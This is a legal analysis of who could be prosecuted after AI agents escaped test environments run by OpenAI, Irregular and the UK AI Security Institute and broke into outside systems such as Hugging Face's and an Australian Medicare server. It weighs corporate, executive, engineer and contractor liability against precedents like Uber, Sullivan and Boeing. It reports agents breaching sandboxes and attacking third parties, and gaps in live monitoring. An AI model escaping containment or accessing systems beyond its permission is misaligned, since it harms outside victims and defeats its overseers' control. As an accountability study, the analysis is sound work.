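Article 10 of the directive looks more promising for a prosecutor. Member states must make a company liable if someone in a leading position commits an offence for its benefit, or if that person's "lack of supervision or control" made it possible for someone under their authority to commit one. Critics accuse the labs of poor supervision. But the supervised person must have committed an offence, and every offence in the directive requires intention. A company would therefore be liable if a manager's poor supervision let an engineer hack a rival, but not if it let an AI agent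 do so, unless a court were willing to treat software as a person. The penalty also need not be criminal. Germany, for example, has no criminal liability for companies and fines them through administrative proceedings.

The directive is a minimum, and national laws can go further. The Dutch criminal code makes it a crime to negligently cause stored data to be unlawfully altered or deleted, if the data are seriously damaged. The maximum prison term is one month, and Dutch prosecutors can charge companies as well as people. This is the closest any of these systems comes to a crime of careless hacking. It could apply to a lab whose agent wiped a Dutch company's records because nobody had checked a connection, but it would not apply to a small test file on a statistics server.

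### Reaching a lab in California

Jurisdiction is the easiest requirement to meet. Australia's computer offences apply to conduct abroad if its result occurs in Australia. The UK can prosecute if the target computer was in the country, and the directive requires EU members to take jurisdiction on the same basis. The Medicare server was Australian, so an Australian court could hear the case even though everyone involved was in the United States.

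Getting a defendant into that court is much harder. Extradition applies to people, not companies, and the American treaties with Australia and the UK require the conduct to be a serious crime in both countries. A prosecutor who relied on the parts of Australian law that are broader than the CFAA, such as its default rule on recklessness, would have to persuade an American judge that the same conduct was a crime in the United States. Where US law requires intentional access and the evidence shows only recklessness, the request would probably fail.

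Extradition can fail even when the conduct is plainly criminal in both countries. The United States spent years trying to extradite Gary McKinnon and Lauri Love, two British men accused of hacking American government computers. The home secretary blocked McKinnon's extradition in 2012, and the High Court blocked Love's in 2018, in both cases largely for health reasons. When another country asks the United States to extradite someone, the US secretary of state makes the final decision. Investigators abroad would also need American help to obtain a lab's internal messages, without which they could hardly prove what its staff knew.

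A foreign court could try the lab without extraditing anyone, but American courts do not generally enforce other countries' criminal fines, so the prosecutor would have to collect from whatever the lab owned or earned locally. PM&C seems to have had this kind of problem in mind when it recommended encouraging labs to set up research, training and safety work in Australia to "maximise leverage" over them. For now, an arrest warrant might deter more than a fine, because an executive facing arrest in Australia or Britain could not easily travel there to meet ministers or customers.

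Australia's proposed offence would need careful drafting to reach foreign labs. Under the rule that now governs Australia's computer offences, a foreigner who acts wholly abroad has a defence if the country where they acted has no corresponding offence. The United States has no crime of failing to prevent an AI model from doing harm, so a Californian lab could argue that its failure took place entirely in California, where it was legal. Parliament could prevent this by choosing one of the Code's broader jurisdiction rules that omit the defence.

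## Who would be charged: the company, executives, engineers or contractors

After an agent breaks into an outside company, a prosecutor in any country has to decide whom to charge: the model, the lab, its executives, the staff who ran the test or any contractor who built it. The prosecution would have to prove different things against each.

### The model

Prosecutors cannot charge the model that did the hacking, because the CFAA punishes only a "person", which it defines as an individual, a company, a school, a government body or a "legal or other entity". Courts would probably reject an argument that the last phrase covers software, because they normally read a catch-all phrase in line with the items before it, which here are all human beings or organisations.

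Gervais and Nay would judge an AI system's intent by how it functions. Even if courts agreed, convicting a model would achieve little, because it has no money to pay a fine and no liberty to lose. A court could order the lab to delete the model, but that would punish the lab, which was not on trial.

### The company

Companies can be fined but not imprisoned, and US law makes them fairly easy to convict once an employee has committed a crime, under a rule called respondeat superior (Latin for "let the master answer"). The rule came from civil law, where employers have long paid for accidents their staff cause at work.

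In *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), the Supreme Court held that a company can be criminally liable for what its employees do as part of their jobs. The railway's managers had secretly refunded part of the published freight rate to sugar shippers, which was a federal crime. The railway objected that a fine would punish innocent shareholders. The Court answered that companies did most of the country's business, that they profited from what their managers did, and that the law could hardly control them if it could punish only individuals. The trial court had fined the railway $108,000 and its assistant traffic manager $6,000.

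Later courts extended the rule to federal crimes generally. Prosecutors must show that an employee committed the crime while doing their job and at least partly for the company's benefit. The employee can be junior and may even have disobeyed orders. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), the Ninth Circuit upheld a hotel company's antitrust conviction even though the purchasing agent who threatened a supplier with a boycott had violated explicit instructions.

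A lab could not escape criminal liability by pointing to a testing policy that an engineer had ignored, because running tests is part of the engineer's job and the lab benefits from the results. Its best defence is that no employee committed a crime.

Prosecutors cannot solve this problem by treating the model as the guilty employee. Respondeat superior attributes a human being's guilt to an employer. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency*, which summarises the case law on people who act for others, treats computer programs as instruments of whoever uses them. If the model is an instrument, it has no intent that a court could attribute to the lab.

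There is a reasonable argument for changing this. The Supreme Court borrowed a civil rule in 1909 because companies would otherwise have escaped punishment, and AI agents now do work that employees used to do. A lab that replaced a human hacking team with AI agents would reduce its exposure to prosecution without making anyone safer. But the Court was applying a statute that expressly made railways answerable for their staff, and Congress has passed nothing similar for AI agents.

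Even without treating the model as an employee, prosecutors might try to combine what several people at a lab knew. The main authority for this is *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), in which a bank failed to report a customer's repeated cash withdrawals of more than $10,000, as the law required. The customer had made each withdrawal by presenting several cheques at once, all for less than that amount. The judge told jurors that the bank knew everything its employees knew collectively, so if one employee knew part of the reporting rule and another knew a different part, the bank knew both.

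The First Circuit approved this instruction. It reasoned that companies divide information among their staff and should not be able to plead ignorance as a result. The jury had convicted the bank on 31 counts, and the fine was $1.24 million.

Other courts have been more cautious. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010), a civil fraud case, the D.C. Circuit refused to let the government prove a guilty state of mind by combining facts known to different employees, who might all have been innocent. A federal judge in San Francisco did allow a version of the theory against PG&E after a gas pipeline explosion killed eight people in San Bruno in 2010. But PG&E had a legal duty to gather information about its pipelines, and the bank had a duty to report. Labs have no comparable federal duty to find out which systems their AI agents have accessed.

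Different people at OpenAI saw the warnings of May and June, and under this theory those warnings together show that the company knew its agents could get out. But by OpenAI's account, no employee knew at the time that the agents were inside Hugging Face's computers, so combining what employees knew cannot show that the company knew it. The bank's offence also had to be wilful, and the First Circuit looked for evidence of that in how the bank and its employees had behaved, rather than simply adding up employees' intentions.

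State prosecutors may face a further obstacle in states that follow the Model Penal Code, where a company is guilty of most serious crimes only if its board or a senior manager authorised, committed or recklessly tolerated them. A junior engineer's crime would not, on its own, make the company guilty.

### Executives

Executives decide how much a lab spends on monitoring and how quickly it releases a model, but they rarely set up a sandbox themselves. To convict an executive of most crimes, prosecutors must prove that he or she took part, or knowingly helped or directed someone who did. The main exception is the responsible corporate officer doctrine, which the Supreme Court developed in two cases about food and drugs.

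In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld, by five votes to four, the conviction of Joseph Dotterweich, who ran a company that repackaged manufacturers' medicines under its own label. Some of its shipments were mislabelled or weaker than they should have been. The jury had convicted Dotterweich but could not agree about the company. The Court did not require proof that he knew anything was wrong with the shipments. It preferred to put the risk on people who could at least check the medicines, since the public could not.

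In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, president of a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees, because he had the authority to prevent or correct a violation and had not done so. Inspectors had found rats in Acme Markets' Philadelphia warehouse in 1970 and in its Baltimore warehouse the next year, and officials had written to him about both. Park, who was fined $250, said he had delegated the problem to people he trusted. An executive can answer such a charge by showing that he was powerless to prevent the violation.

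The doctrine can also lead to prison. Jack DeCoster and his son Peter ran an Iowa egg company whose eggs caused a salmonella outbreak in 2010 that may have made 56,000 people ill. Both pleaded guilty as responsible officers but said they had not known the eggs were contaminated. The judge sentenced each to three months, and the Eighth Circuit upheld the sentences by two votes to one in *United States v. DeCoster* (2016). One judge in the majority wrote separately that the men had been negligent, and rejected the idea that the law would punish them for their employees' faults alone.

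A lab executive who received reports of escaped agents and left the matter to subordinates would be in a position much like Park's. But Park's food and drug offence required no guilty state of mind, whereas every CFAA offence that might cover a break-in requires one. Courts have resisted using the responsible corporate officer doctrine to avoid such a requirement. In *United States v. MacDonald & Watson Waste Oil* (1991), a hazardous waste case, the First Circuit overturned a company president's conviction because the trial judge had allowed his position to substitute for proof of what he knew.

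Congress could write a computer offence that works like the food and drug law, under which executives can be convicted without knowing of the violation. The original reasoning would carry over quite well, because Hugging Face could no more inspect OpenAI's sandbox than Dotterweich's customers could test their medicines. Under present law, though, prosecutors need evidence of what the executive personally knew and decided, such as Blankenship's recordings of his own conversations. The usual defence would be that the warnings never reached the executive, or arrived as a line in a summary that did not indicate any danger to outsiders.

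### Engineers and contractors

Prosecutors would have to work out who set up, approved and monitored each test. On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) described two incidents in tests by outside evaluators, the UK AI Security Institute and Irregular. It distinguished these incidents from the Hugging Face attack, which happened during a test OpenAI was running itself. OpenAI therefore can't blame a contractor for that attack. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of 'misconfigurations'* wrongly included the Hugging Face attack when it reported that all the incidents revealed so far had involved Irregular's environment.

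| Test | Who built the environment | Internet connection | Who was watching | Who noticed the break-in or escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's test before the Hugging Face attack | OpenAI | Restricted; agents got out through unknown flaws | OpenAI's on-call staff, without the monitors that read agents' reasoning | Hugging Face |
| Irregular's tests of models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | Irregular | Open by mistake | Anthropic concedes that live monitoring would have helped | Anthropic, months later, from its logs |
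| The UK institute's test, begun 25 July | The institute | Open on purpose | The institute's security team | The institute, on 28 July |

Irregular accepts in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that its own engineers chose the fictional company name that turned out to belong to a real one. They had checked the name against existing companies and websites but missed a little-known domain, which Irregular attributes to "human oversight".

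It is less clear who left the connection open. Anthropic blames a "misunderstanding" between the two companies. Irregular says access was "unintentionally made available", but it also plans to document each test's setup and assumptions more clearly with its customers. Someone at Irregular may therefore have switched the connection on, believing the customer wanted it. That person would have known that the model could reach the internet, but not that it would attack a third party.

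A prosecutor could not establish the missing knowledge by combining what the two companies knew. Anthropic had written the prompt that told the model it was offline, and Irregular, its supplier, had built the network, but the collective-knowledge theory combines only what employees of the same company know.

Irregular's best defence is that it made an honest mistake with rare effects. It says the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, and that it is hard for monitoring software to distinguish a real attack from thousands of simulated ones. A prosecutor would reply that Irregular's business is running such tests safely. Justin Elze, chief technology officer at the security consultancy TrustedSec, made the same point in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, calling it a problem "you would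 have solved before offering your testing services". Irregular also says it usually completes these evaluations in 48 to 72 hours. A jury might see that as a reason it missed things or as a sign of haste.

The duration matters more than the speed, because one open connection can be an oversight, but several months of them suggest that nobody was checking. Constantin (2026) reported in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that the break-ins happened in May. Anthropic dates the earliest of its first three to April, and in September it added the one from January, which happened in another exercise by the same contractor, Irregular. So models were getting onto the internet from Irregular's exercises, on and off, for several months before anyone noticed.

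Irregular says the disclosures all concern one underlying issue from a single scenario, but Anthropic described a different fictional scenario for each of its first three incidents. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that a shared cause does not make several incidents into one. He also noticed that Irregular gave three explanations for the name clash: its staff made a mistake, the real domain was obscure, and new domains can appear after a test has been designed. Which explanation is true would matter in court. If the domain did not exist when Irregular checked, the check was not careless, although Irregular could still have repeated it before each run.

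All of this is evidence of negligence, perhaps serious negligence, which US computer-crime law does not punish. Anthropic told Irregular about the incidents on 27 July, so if the same connection were open in a test today, Irregular's engineers could no longer say they were unaware of the problem.

A lab cannot always avoid criminal liability by hiring a contractor. In *United States v. Parfait Powder Puff* (1947), the Seventh Circuit upheld the conviction of a cosmetics company whose outside manufacturer had switched to a harmful ingredient without the company's knowledge. But that case was also brought under the food and drug law, where ignorance was no defense.

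The UK institute's testers could not claim ignorance of a connection they had opened themselves, but they have a good answer to a charge of recklessness. According to OpenAI, they named the networks that agents could attack, listed several systems as off limits, and contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it. They did not tell the agents how they could use the open internet, and the institute accepts that this may have contributed to what happened. A court would probably consider testers who opened a connection and watched it less reckless than testers who assumed it was closed and did not check.

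The OpenAI staff most exposed to prosecution are those who let the test continue after the alert of 27 June and resumed testing after the outage in July. They would say that they saw a nuisance on the company's own network and fixed it. There is little public evidence to test that claim against, though a grand jury could demand the staff's messages. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, so what the public knows about the earlier decisions comes mainly from OpenAI.

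A junior engineer who wrote a warning that a manager ignored would make a better witness than defendant. Prosecutors often give such people immunity in return for testimony.

### Uber's safety driver

At least one company has already faced a criminal investigation over its testing of dangerous software. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The Uber employee in the driver's seat, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to watch the road and take over if the software failed, but her phone was streaming a television show, and she was looking down until about a second before the impact.

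The National Transportation Safety Board concluded that Vasquez's distraction was the probable cause, but it also criticised Uber at length. The software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. It had also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, and seldom checked whether they were paying attention. Five days before the crash, Uber manager Robbie Miller had emailed executives to warn that the test cars were having frequent accidents, as The Information later reported.

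In March 2019 the county attorney reviewing the case, Sheila Polk, announced that she had found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable, but did not give detailed reasons. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. Vasquez pleaded guilty in 2023 to endangerment, which in Arizona requires recklessness, and received three years' probation.

Uber's test closely resembled OpenAI's. Uber had switched off a safeguard to suit its testing, reduced human supervision and received an internal warning. Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher who studies how people work with automated systems, calls an operator in Vasquez's position a "moral crumple zone" because the operator takes the blame for a failure that others helped to cause.

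But Vasquez was easier to prosecute than most engineers would be. Someone had died, and Arizona punishes deaths caused by carelessness. Her task was simple, and a camera inside the car had filmed her neglecting it. An engineer who misreads one alert among many has a much better excuse.

### Uber's security chief

Joseph Sullivan's case began in 2014, when someone accessed data on tens of thousands of Uber drivers and the FTC started to investigate Uber's security. Sullivan became Uber's chief security officer the next year and helped lead its response to the FTC. In October 2016 hackers used the same method to steal the names and licence numbers of nearly 600,000 people.

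Sullivan did not tell the FTC. According to the Justice Department, he said "we can't let this get out" and had staff track down the hackers. He and others arranged to pay them $100,000 through Uber's bug bounty programme, which rewards researchers who report security flaws. In return, the hackers promised to delete the data and signed non-disclosure agreements that described the theft as research. Sullivan then approved statements to the FTC that Uber encrypted its stored data, although he knew from the hack that some of it was not. When a new chief executive arrived in 2017, Sullivan told him that the hackers had downloaded nothing. The chief executive discovered the truth, fired him and disclosed the breach.

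A jury convicted Sullivan in 2022 of obstructing a federal agency's proceeding and of misprision of a felony. The Record's *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan* describes misprision as knowing about a felony and concealing it instead of reporting it. Prosecutors had dropped three fraud charges before the trial. Judge William Orrick sentenced him to three years' probation but warned that the next such defendant would go to prison, "even if the defendant had the character of Pope Francis".

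The Ninth Circuit affirmed both convictions in an opinion by Judge McKeown (2025). It rejected Sullivan's argument that the agreement with the hackers had authorised their access retroactively, so a lab could not escape liability by getting the victim's permission afterwards. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 29 June 2026 (*Order List*, 2026).

Uber avoided charges by signing a non-prosecution agreement in 2022. It admitted that its staff had failed to report the breach to the FTC and agreed to help prosecute Sullivan. An Uber lawyer who had worked on the agreements with the hackers testified under immunity. Prosecutors did not charge Travis Kalanick, the chief executive at the time of the breach, though he had known about it.

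### Charges for a cover-up

Sullivan's case is the more relevant precedent for the labs because prosecutors did not have to prove that he intended any hacking. To convict him of obstruction, they had to show that a federal agency had a pending proceeding, that he knew about it, and that he deliberately and corruptly tried to impede it. The Justice Department now accepts that prosecutors must also show a connection between the defendant's conduct and the proceeding. The maximum sentence is five years.

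A lab that concealed a first incident would not necessarily commit this offence, since there may be no proceeding to obstruct. The risk is greater now because the same statute protects inquiries by congressional committees, and Senator Hawley had opened a congressional investigation by September, according to Tucker. An executive who sent a committee a false account of an incident could face the same charge as Sullivan.

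Two other offences cover much of the remaining conduct. One, punishable by up to five years in prison, is knowingly making a materially false statement to a federal agency. The other, punishable by up to 20 years, is destroying or falsifying records to impede a federal investigation, including one that has not started yet. Deleting an AI agent's logs after a break-in to keep them from the FBI would fit the second offence.

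Misprision would be much harder to use. Sullivan concealed a felony committed by two hackers, who both pleaded guilty. If an AI agent breaks into a company and nobody at the lab intended it, there may be no felony to conceal.

Delay or silence alone is not enough for any of these charges, unless the law required the lab to speak. Irregular told the affected labs in late July, and Constantin reports that the labs made their announcements over seven weeks, with Google last. OpenAI took weeks to tell Australia about the Medicare breach. Neither delay shows that anyone lied to a federal agency or destroyed evidence. California's complaint that OpenAI answered subpoenas with redacted messages is not evidence of falsification either, since companies routinely redact documents and then argue about the redactions in court.

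### Who is most exposed

In the two Uber cases, prosecutors charged the person nearest the controls, Vasquez, and the person who hid the event, Sullivan, which fits both theories about who gets charged. Two cases are too few to prove a pattern, and other cases went differently. Prosecutors charged Hanousek rather than the man driving the backhoe, and their manslaughter cases against BP's rig supervisors failed.

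The law itself gives a better reason to expect concealment charges. If a break-in's only losses are data and money, prosecutors cannot charge the person operating the system for carelessness alone, but they can charge someone who lies about the break-in. Lies also tend to leave evidence, such as emails, signatures and witnesses.

The table ranks the possible defendants, assuming that nobody is hurt and nobody at the lab wanted the break-in. The defendant ranked 1 is the most likely to face a federal or state charge. The description matters more than the rank, because even that defendant would probably not be charged over an unforeseen first incident. If an incident is repeated after warnings, the company ranks above its staff. Prosecutors must prove that an employee committed a crime, but they can charge the company without charging that employee, and the company has money and a reason to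 settle. If someone conceals an incident, the person who directed the concealment ranks first, as in Sullivan's case.

| Possible defendant | Unforeseen first incident | Repeat after warnings | Concealed incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | 1. Very unlikely: no employee has committed a crime | 1. Unlikely, but possible if an employee knew of a break-in and let it continue | 2. Fairly likely, probably ending in a settlement |
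| Executives, including security chiefs | 4. Very unlikely: too far from the test | 3. Unlikely without proof that they knew of the break-in | 1. Likely, if they mislead a federal investigation or falsify records |
| Engineers and test managers | 2. Very unlikely: at most negligent | 2. Unlikely, but possible for a manager who watched a break-in and did not stop it | 3. Possible if they deleted or altered logs; otherwise more useful as witnesses |
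| Outside testing contractor | 3. Very unlikely: at most negligent | 4. Unlikely, unless its own staff knew of a break-in and let it continue | 4. Possible if it joined in the deception |
| The AI model | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |

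## What the record of corporate prosecutions and deferred prosecution agreements shows

Federal courts sentenced 110 organisations in the fiscal year ending in September 2025. Few resembled a frontier lab. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentenced Organizations* reports that 66 per cent had fewer than 50 employees and only 7 per cent were publicly traded. More than a third had committed environmental crimes, and almost a quarter had committed fraud. The Commission has no separate category for computer crime. It put four cases under "other" and may have counted a hacking case as fraud, but companies are clearly rarely convicted of hacking.

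### How many companies face charges

Federal prosecutors convict far fewer companies than they did in 2000. The table's figures up to 2024 come from *Federal Data Shows Steep DOJ Enforcement Drop in Fiscal Year 2024* (Claypool, 2025), compiled for the consumer group Public Citizen. The 2025 figures come from the U.S. Sentencing Commission and from *Corporate Resolutions 2025 Year-End Update* (2026) by Gibson Dunn, a law firm that defends companies.

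| Fiscal year | Organisations sentenced | DPAs and NPAs |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 304 | 2 |
| 2005 | 187 | 16 |
| 2010 | 149 | 26 |
| 2015 | 181 | 73 |
| 2020 | 94 | 45 |
| 2023 | 113 | 14 |
| 2024 | 80 | 17 |
| 2025 | 110 | 14 (calendar year) |

The 2015 peak is misleading because dozens of Swiss banks signed non-prosecution agreements around then under a single programme addressing tax evasion. Even without them, settlements became much more common after 2004 and have since become rarer. The increase in convictions in 2025 is weak evidence about the present administration, since courts often sentence a company years after the investigation began.

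Large companies are much less likely than others to plead guilty. By June 2020, the Corporate Prosecution Registry, a database run by Duke University and the University of Virginia, held 3,485 cases, of which 79 per cent had ended in guilty pleas, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Jon Ashley on the Corporate Prosecution Registry*. In foreign-bribery cases, where most defendants are large multinationals, the figure was 26 per cent. An earlier count in Corporate Crime Reporter's *New Corporate Crime Database Up and Running* found that 47 per cent of cases against large public companies had ended in pleas. Common Dreams (2024) reported that 10 of the 14 companies that got a deferred prosecution or non-prosecution agreement in one year had at least 5,000 employees.

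Corporate Crime Reporter attributes the difference to bargaining power, since large companies can afford the best lawyers. That is probably part of the reason. Prosecutors also have more reason to worry about the employees and shareholders of a large company, and large companies tend to commit different crimes from small ones. Whatever the cause, a lab facing a federal charge could reasonably expect an offer to settle.

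Nobody has a complete count of these cases. The Sentencing Commission counts only convictions, so its figures exclude DPAs and NPAs. The Justice Department has not published its internal list of agreements. Law firms and academics work from court records and press releases, and their totals differ widely. For 2025, the law firm Gibson Dunn counted 74 pleas, agreements and declinations (announced decisions not to prosecute), while the law firm Paul Weiss counted 34. Federal figures also exclude state prosecutions, such as the one against PG&E.

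The data also omit investigations that prosecutors quietly drop, an outcome that Claypool notes defence lawyers openly seek. Nobody knows how many corporate crimes never reach a prosecutor. The data therefore show what happens to companies once prosecutors act, but not how likely a company that breaks the law is to face charges.

### How often employees face charges too

When a large company settles, its employees are usually not prosecuted. Garrett (2016), in *The Metamorphosis of Corporate Criminal Prosecutions*, studied 306 deferred prosecution and non-prosecution agreements from 2001 to 2014. Prosecutors charged individuals in 104 of those cases (34 per cent). Most of the 414 people they charged were middle managers. Those who went to prison received 40 months on average, but more than 40 per cent received no prison time. In 2015, prosecutors signed a deferred prosecution agreement with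 General Motors, which had concealed defects that killed more than a hundred people, but they charged no employees.

In 2015 Sally Yates, then deputy attorney general, told Justice Department prosecutors to give companies credit for cooperating only if they identified everyone involved in the misconduct. She did not want companies to offer up "the vice president in charge of going to jail". *Declining Corporate Prosecutions* (Garrett, 2020) found that the policy made no noticeable difference. Prosecutors charged individuals in 134 of 497 agreements from 2001 to 2018, or 27 per cent. If that count is comparable with Garrett's earlier one, which ended in 2014, they charged individuals in only about 30 of the 191 agreements added since, or 16 per cent. Agreements with Swiss banks may have lowered that figure, and prosecutors may have charged some people later.

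The Sentencing Commission's figures differ greatly from Garrett's. In 2025, prosecutors separately indicted at least one person in 62 per cent of the cases where a court convicted an organisation. But most of those organisations were small, and 23 per cent of the individuals were owners. When one person owns and runs a waste-hauling firm, proving the firm guilty often requires proving that the owner is guilty too. At a lab with thousands of employees, different people may approve a test, run it and receive the alerts, so Garrett's figures are the better guide.

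### How a DPA works

A company's lawyers negotiate a deferred prosecution agreement with prosecutors in private, usually after the company has paid another law firm to investigate what happened. Prosecutors then file a charge in court together with the agreement. The company admits to a written statement of facts, gives up its right to a speedy trial, and agrees not to rely on the time limit for prosecution. It also pays a penalty and promises reforms. Most agreements last two or three years.

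The reforms can be vague. Most agreements require a fine, ethics training, and a better compliance programme, often described only as "effective", according to an essay in The New York Review of Books. A useful DPA with a lab would have to be much more specific, for instance by requiring staff to check every connection before a test and to monitor the agents live.

Some agreements also require the company to pay an outside monitor to check its progress and report to prosecutors. Others have the company report on itself. According to Gibson Dunn, 39 per cent of the 2025 DPAs, NPAs and declinations for which it had data required a monitor or self-reporting, compared with 73 per cent in 2020. In 2025 the Justice Department also ended several monitorships early and adopted a policy of imposing fewer and narrower ones.

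If the company keeps its promises, prosecutors ask the judge to dismiss the charge, and the company avoids a conviction. If it breaks them, prosecutors can take the case to trial and use the company's admissions as evidence. Under most agreements, prosecutors alone decide whether the company has breached the terms.

Judges have very little control over deferred prosecution agreements (DPAs). In 2015, Judge Richard Leon refused to approve a DPA with Fokker Services, a Dutch aerospace company accused of breaking US sanctions, partly because prosecutors had charged no individuals and some of the staff involved had kept their jobs. An appeals court reversed him the next year, ruling that a judge cannot reject a DPA for being too lenient. Another appeals court ruled in 2017 that the judge overseeing a DPA with the bank HSBC could not release the monitor's report to the public. A non-prosecution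 agreement involves no judge, because prosecutors file nothing in court.

Since no court tests the legal theory behind a DPA, prosecutors can obtain one in a case they might lose at trial. To avoid an indictment, a lab might sign an agreement over a break-in even though prosecutors could not prove intentional access. The lab would pay a penalty and change its practices, but the agreement would set no precedent, so it would not clarify for other labs what the CFAA requires.

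Companies that break the law again often get another agreement. Public Citizen's *Soft on Corporate Crime* identified 38 companies that faced a new federal criminal case after signing a deferred prosecution or non-prosecution agreement, and 24 of them received at least one more. According to Claypool, repeat offenders account for 15 per cent of the agreements with large companies. These figures need some caution, since a bank with 200,000 employees can commit two unrelated crimes in different countries. But they suggest that a lab would not necessarily face trial after a second incident.

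### Boeing

The prosecution of Boeing shows how a DPA can fail. Two of the company's 737 MAX airliners crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a new flight-control system repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down. Boeing later admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about how the system worked. As a result, pilots' manuals and training materials in the United States did not mention the system.

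In January 2021, prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States and signed a three-year DPA the same day. Of the more than $2.5 billion Boeing agreed to pay, $1.77 billion was compensation for airlines, $500 million was for the victims' families, and $243.6 million was the criminal penalty. Prosecutors did not require an independent monitor, saying that the misconduct was not widespread and that senior managers had not taken part.

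The only person to stand trial was Mark Forkner, Boeing's former chief technical pilot for the 737 MAX. Prosecutors charged him with defrauding the company's airline customers. His lawyers called him a scapegoat, and in March 2022 a Texas jury acquitted him after deliberating for less than two hours.

On 5 January 2024, two days before the DPA was due to expire, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Nobody died, but the accident renewed scrutiny of Boeing's safety practices. In May, the Justice Department told the court that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up and enforce an adequate programme to prevent fraud. Boeing disputed this but agreed in July to plead guilty, pay another $243.6 million, and work under an independent monitor for three years.

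Judge Reed O'Connor had already described Boeing's offence as possibly "the deadliest corporate crime in U.S. history". He had more power over a guilty plea than over a DPA, and in December 2024 he used it to reject the plea deal. He objected to a diversity requirement for selecting the monitor and to the court's small role in choosing and supervising that person.

His decision led to a more lenient deal in May 2025, when the new administration gave Boeing an NPA in place of the guilty plea. Common Dreams, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Boeing paid a $243 million fine and avoided a conviction. The company also promised more money for the families and for safety work, and hired a compliance consultant instead of a court-supervised monitor. When prosecutors asked O'Connor to dismiss the charge, he said he did not think dismissal was in the public interest, but he granted the request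 in November 2025 because he believed the law gave him no choice.

The Boeing case took seven years from the first crash to the dismissal. Prosecutors had 346 deaths, a signed confession and a finding of breach, but convicted neither the company nor any employee. A prosecutor bringing a case against a lab over the 2026 break-ins would have no deaths and a much weaker legal theory. But Boeing had to pay billions of dollars, which a lab's directors would not consider trivial.

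### Companies charged with hacking

Ticketmaster's deferred prosecution agreement of December 2020 is the closest computer-crime precedent. Its parent company, Live Nation, had hired a former executive of CrowdSurge, a smaller rival that helped artists sell tickets directly to fans. He had kept log-in details from his old job and shared them with his new colleagues, who used them to study CrowdSurge's unreleased ticket pages and try to win over its clients. At a company meeting in 2014, he logged in to a CrowdSurge account in front of at least 14 employees.

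Prosecutors charged Ticketmaster with five counts of computer intrusion and wire fraud. The company paid a $10 million fine and agreed to report to prosecutors every year for three years. Zeeshan Zaidi, the head of the division involved, had already pleaded guilty to conspiracy. Live Nation had also paid $110 million, 11 times the fine, to settle the rival's civil suit in 2018.

At least one company has been convicted under the CFAA. In 2011, TomorrowNow, a subsidiary of the German software company SAP, pleaded guilty to 11 counts of unauthorised access and one of copyright infringement. Its employees had used customers' log-ins to download software and support files in bulk from Oracle, SAP's rival. TomorrowNow was fined $20 million, and SAP later paid more than $350 million to settle Oracle's civil suit. Prosecutors did not charge SAP, which had closed TomorrowNow in 2008.

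Prosecutors sometimes charge only the employee who did the hacking. Chris Correa, an executive with the St Louis Cardinals baseball team, received 46 months in prison in 2016 for breaking into the Houston Astros' scouting database, but prosecutors did not charge the Cardinals.

In all three cases, employees knowingly used log-ins they had no right to use in order to beat a competitor. A prosecutor could prove intentional access from the log-in records and emails, and respondeat superior made it easy to hold the company responsible. None of these cases involved software that went further than its operators wanted. Ticketmaster would be a close precedent if a lab's engineers directed an agent to break into a rival lab, but it is little help in prosecuting a lab whose agent escaped from a test.

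### The fear of destroying a company

Prosecutors often explain their caution with large companies by citing Arthur Andersen, once one of the world's five largest accounting firms. It audited Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding huge debts. As regulators began to investigate, Andersen staff shredded large quantities of Enron documents. Prosecutors indicted the firm for obstruction in March 2002, and a jury convicted it in June.

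Andersen had about 28,000 employees in the United States, and most of them had nothing to do with Enron. Clients started leaving soon after the indictment, and the firm stopped auditing public companies that August. Almost nothing was left of the firm by 2005, when the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction because the judge had let jurors convict Andersen without finding that it knew it was doing wrong.

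The Justice Department revised its guidelines on charging companies the year after the conviction, and deferred prosecution and non-prosecution agreements became common soon afterwards. Under the guidelines, prosecutors should consider how serious the offence was, whether the company cooperated, and what a conviction would do to employees, shareholders and others who did nothing wrong. Garrett points out that prosecutors can weigh these factors however they like. A company might therefore face or escape charges whether or not it reported itself.

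Andersen may be a poor guide to what a conviction would do to other companies. An accounting firm depends on its reputation for honesty, and a convicted one cannot audit companies listed on American exchanges. In a 2013 study, the legal scholar Gabriel Markoff looked for publicly traded companies that had failed because of a federal conviction between 2001 and 2010, and found none.

An AI lab would probably survive a conviction too. It needs no licence to sell access to its models, and customers who depend on them could not easily switch all at once. It could still lose government contracts, since agencies can bar convicted companies from bidding. Prosecutors might hesitate to weaken a company that many politicians regard as important in the competition with China. Boeing, a major exporter and defence contractor, benefited from similar concerns.

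### What the Justice Department wants to prosecute

In May 2025, the Justice Department's Criminal Division announced new priorities for corporate crime and said it wanted investigations to place less of a burden on companies that obey the law. According to Gibson Dunn, the priorities include healthcare fraud, tariff evasion, foreign bribery, money laundering, sanctions violations and fraud against ordinary investors. Hacking by companies is not on the list, and President Trump's June 2026 order on hacking with AI only partly fills that gap.

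The department also has fewer people for this work. *Trends in White Collar Crime 2025* (2026), by the economic consultancy Brattle, reports that the department moved prosecutors to other priorities and reduced investigators' support for white-collar cases.

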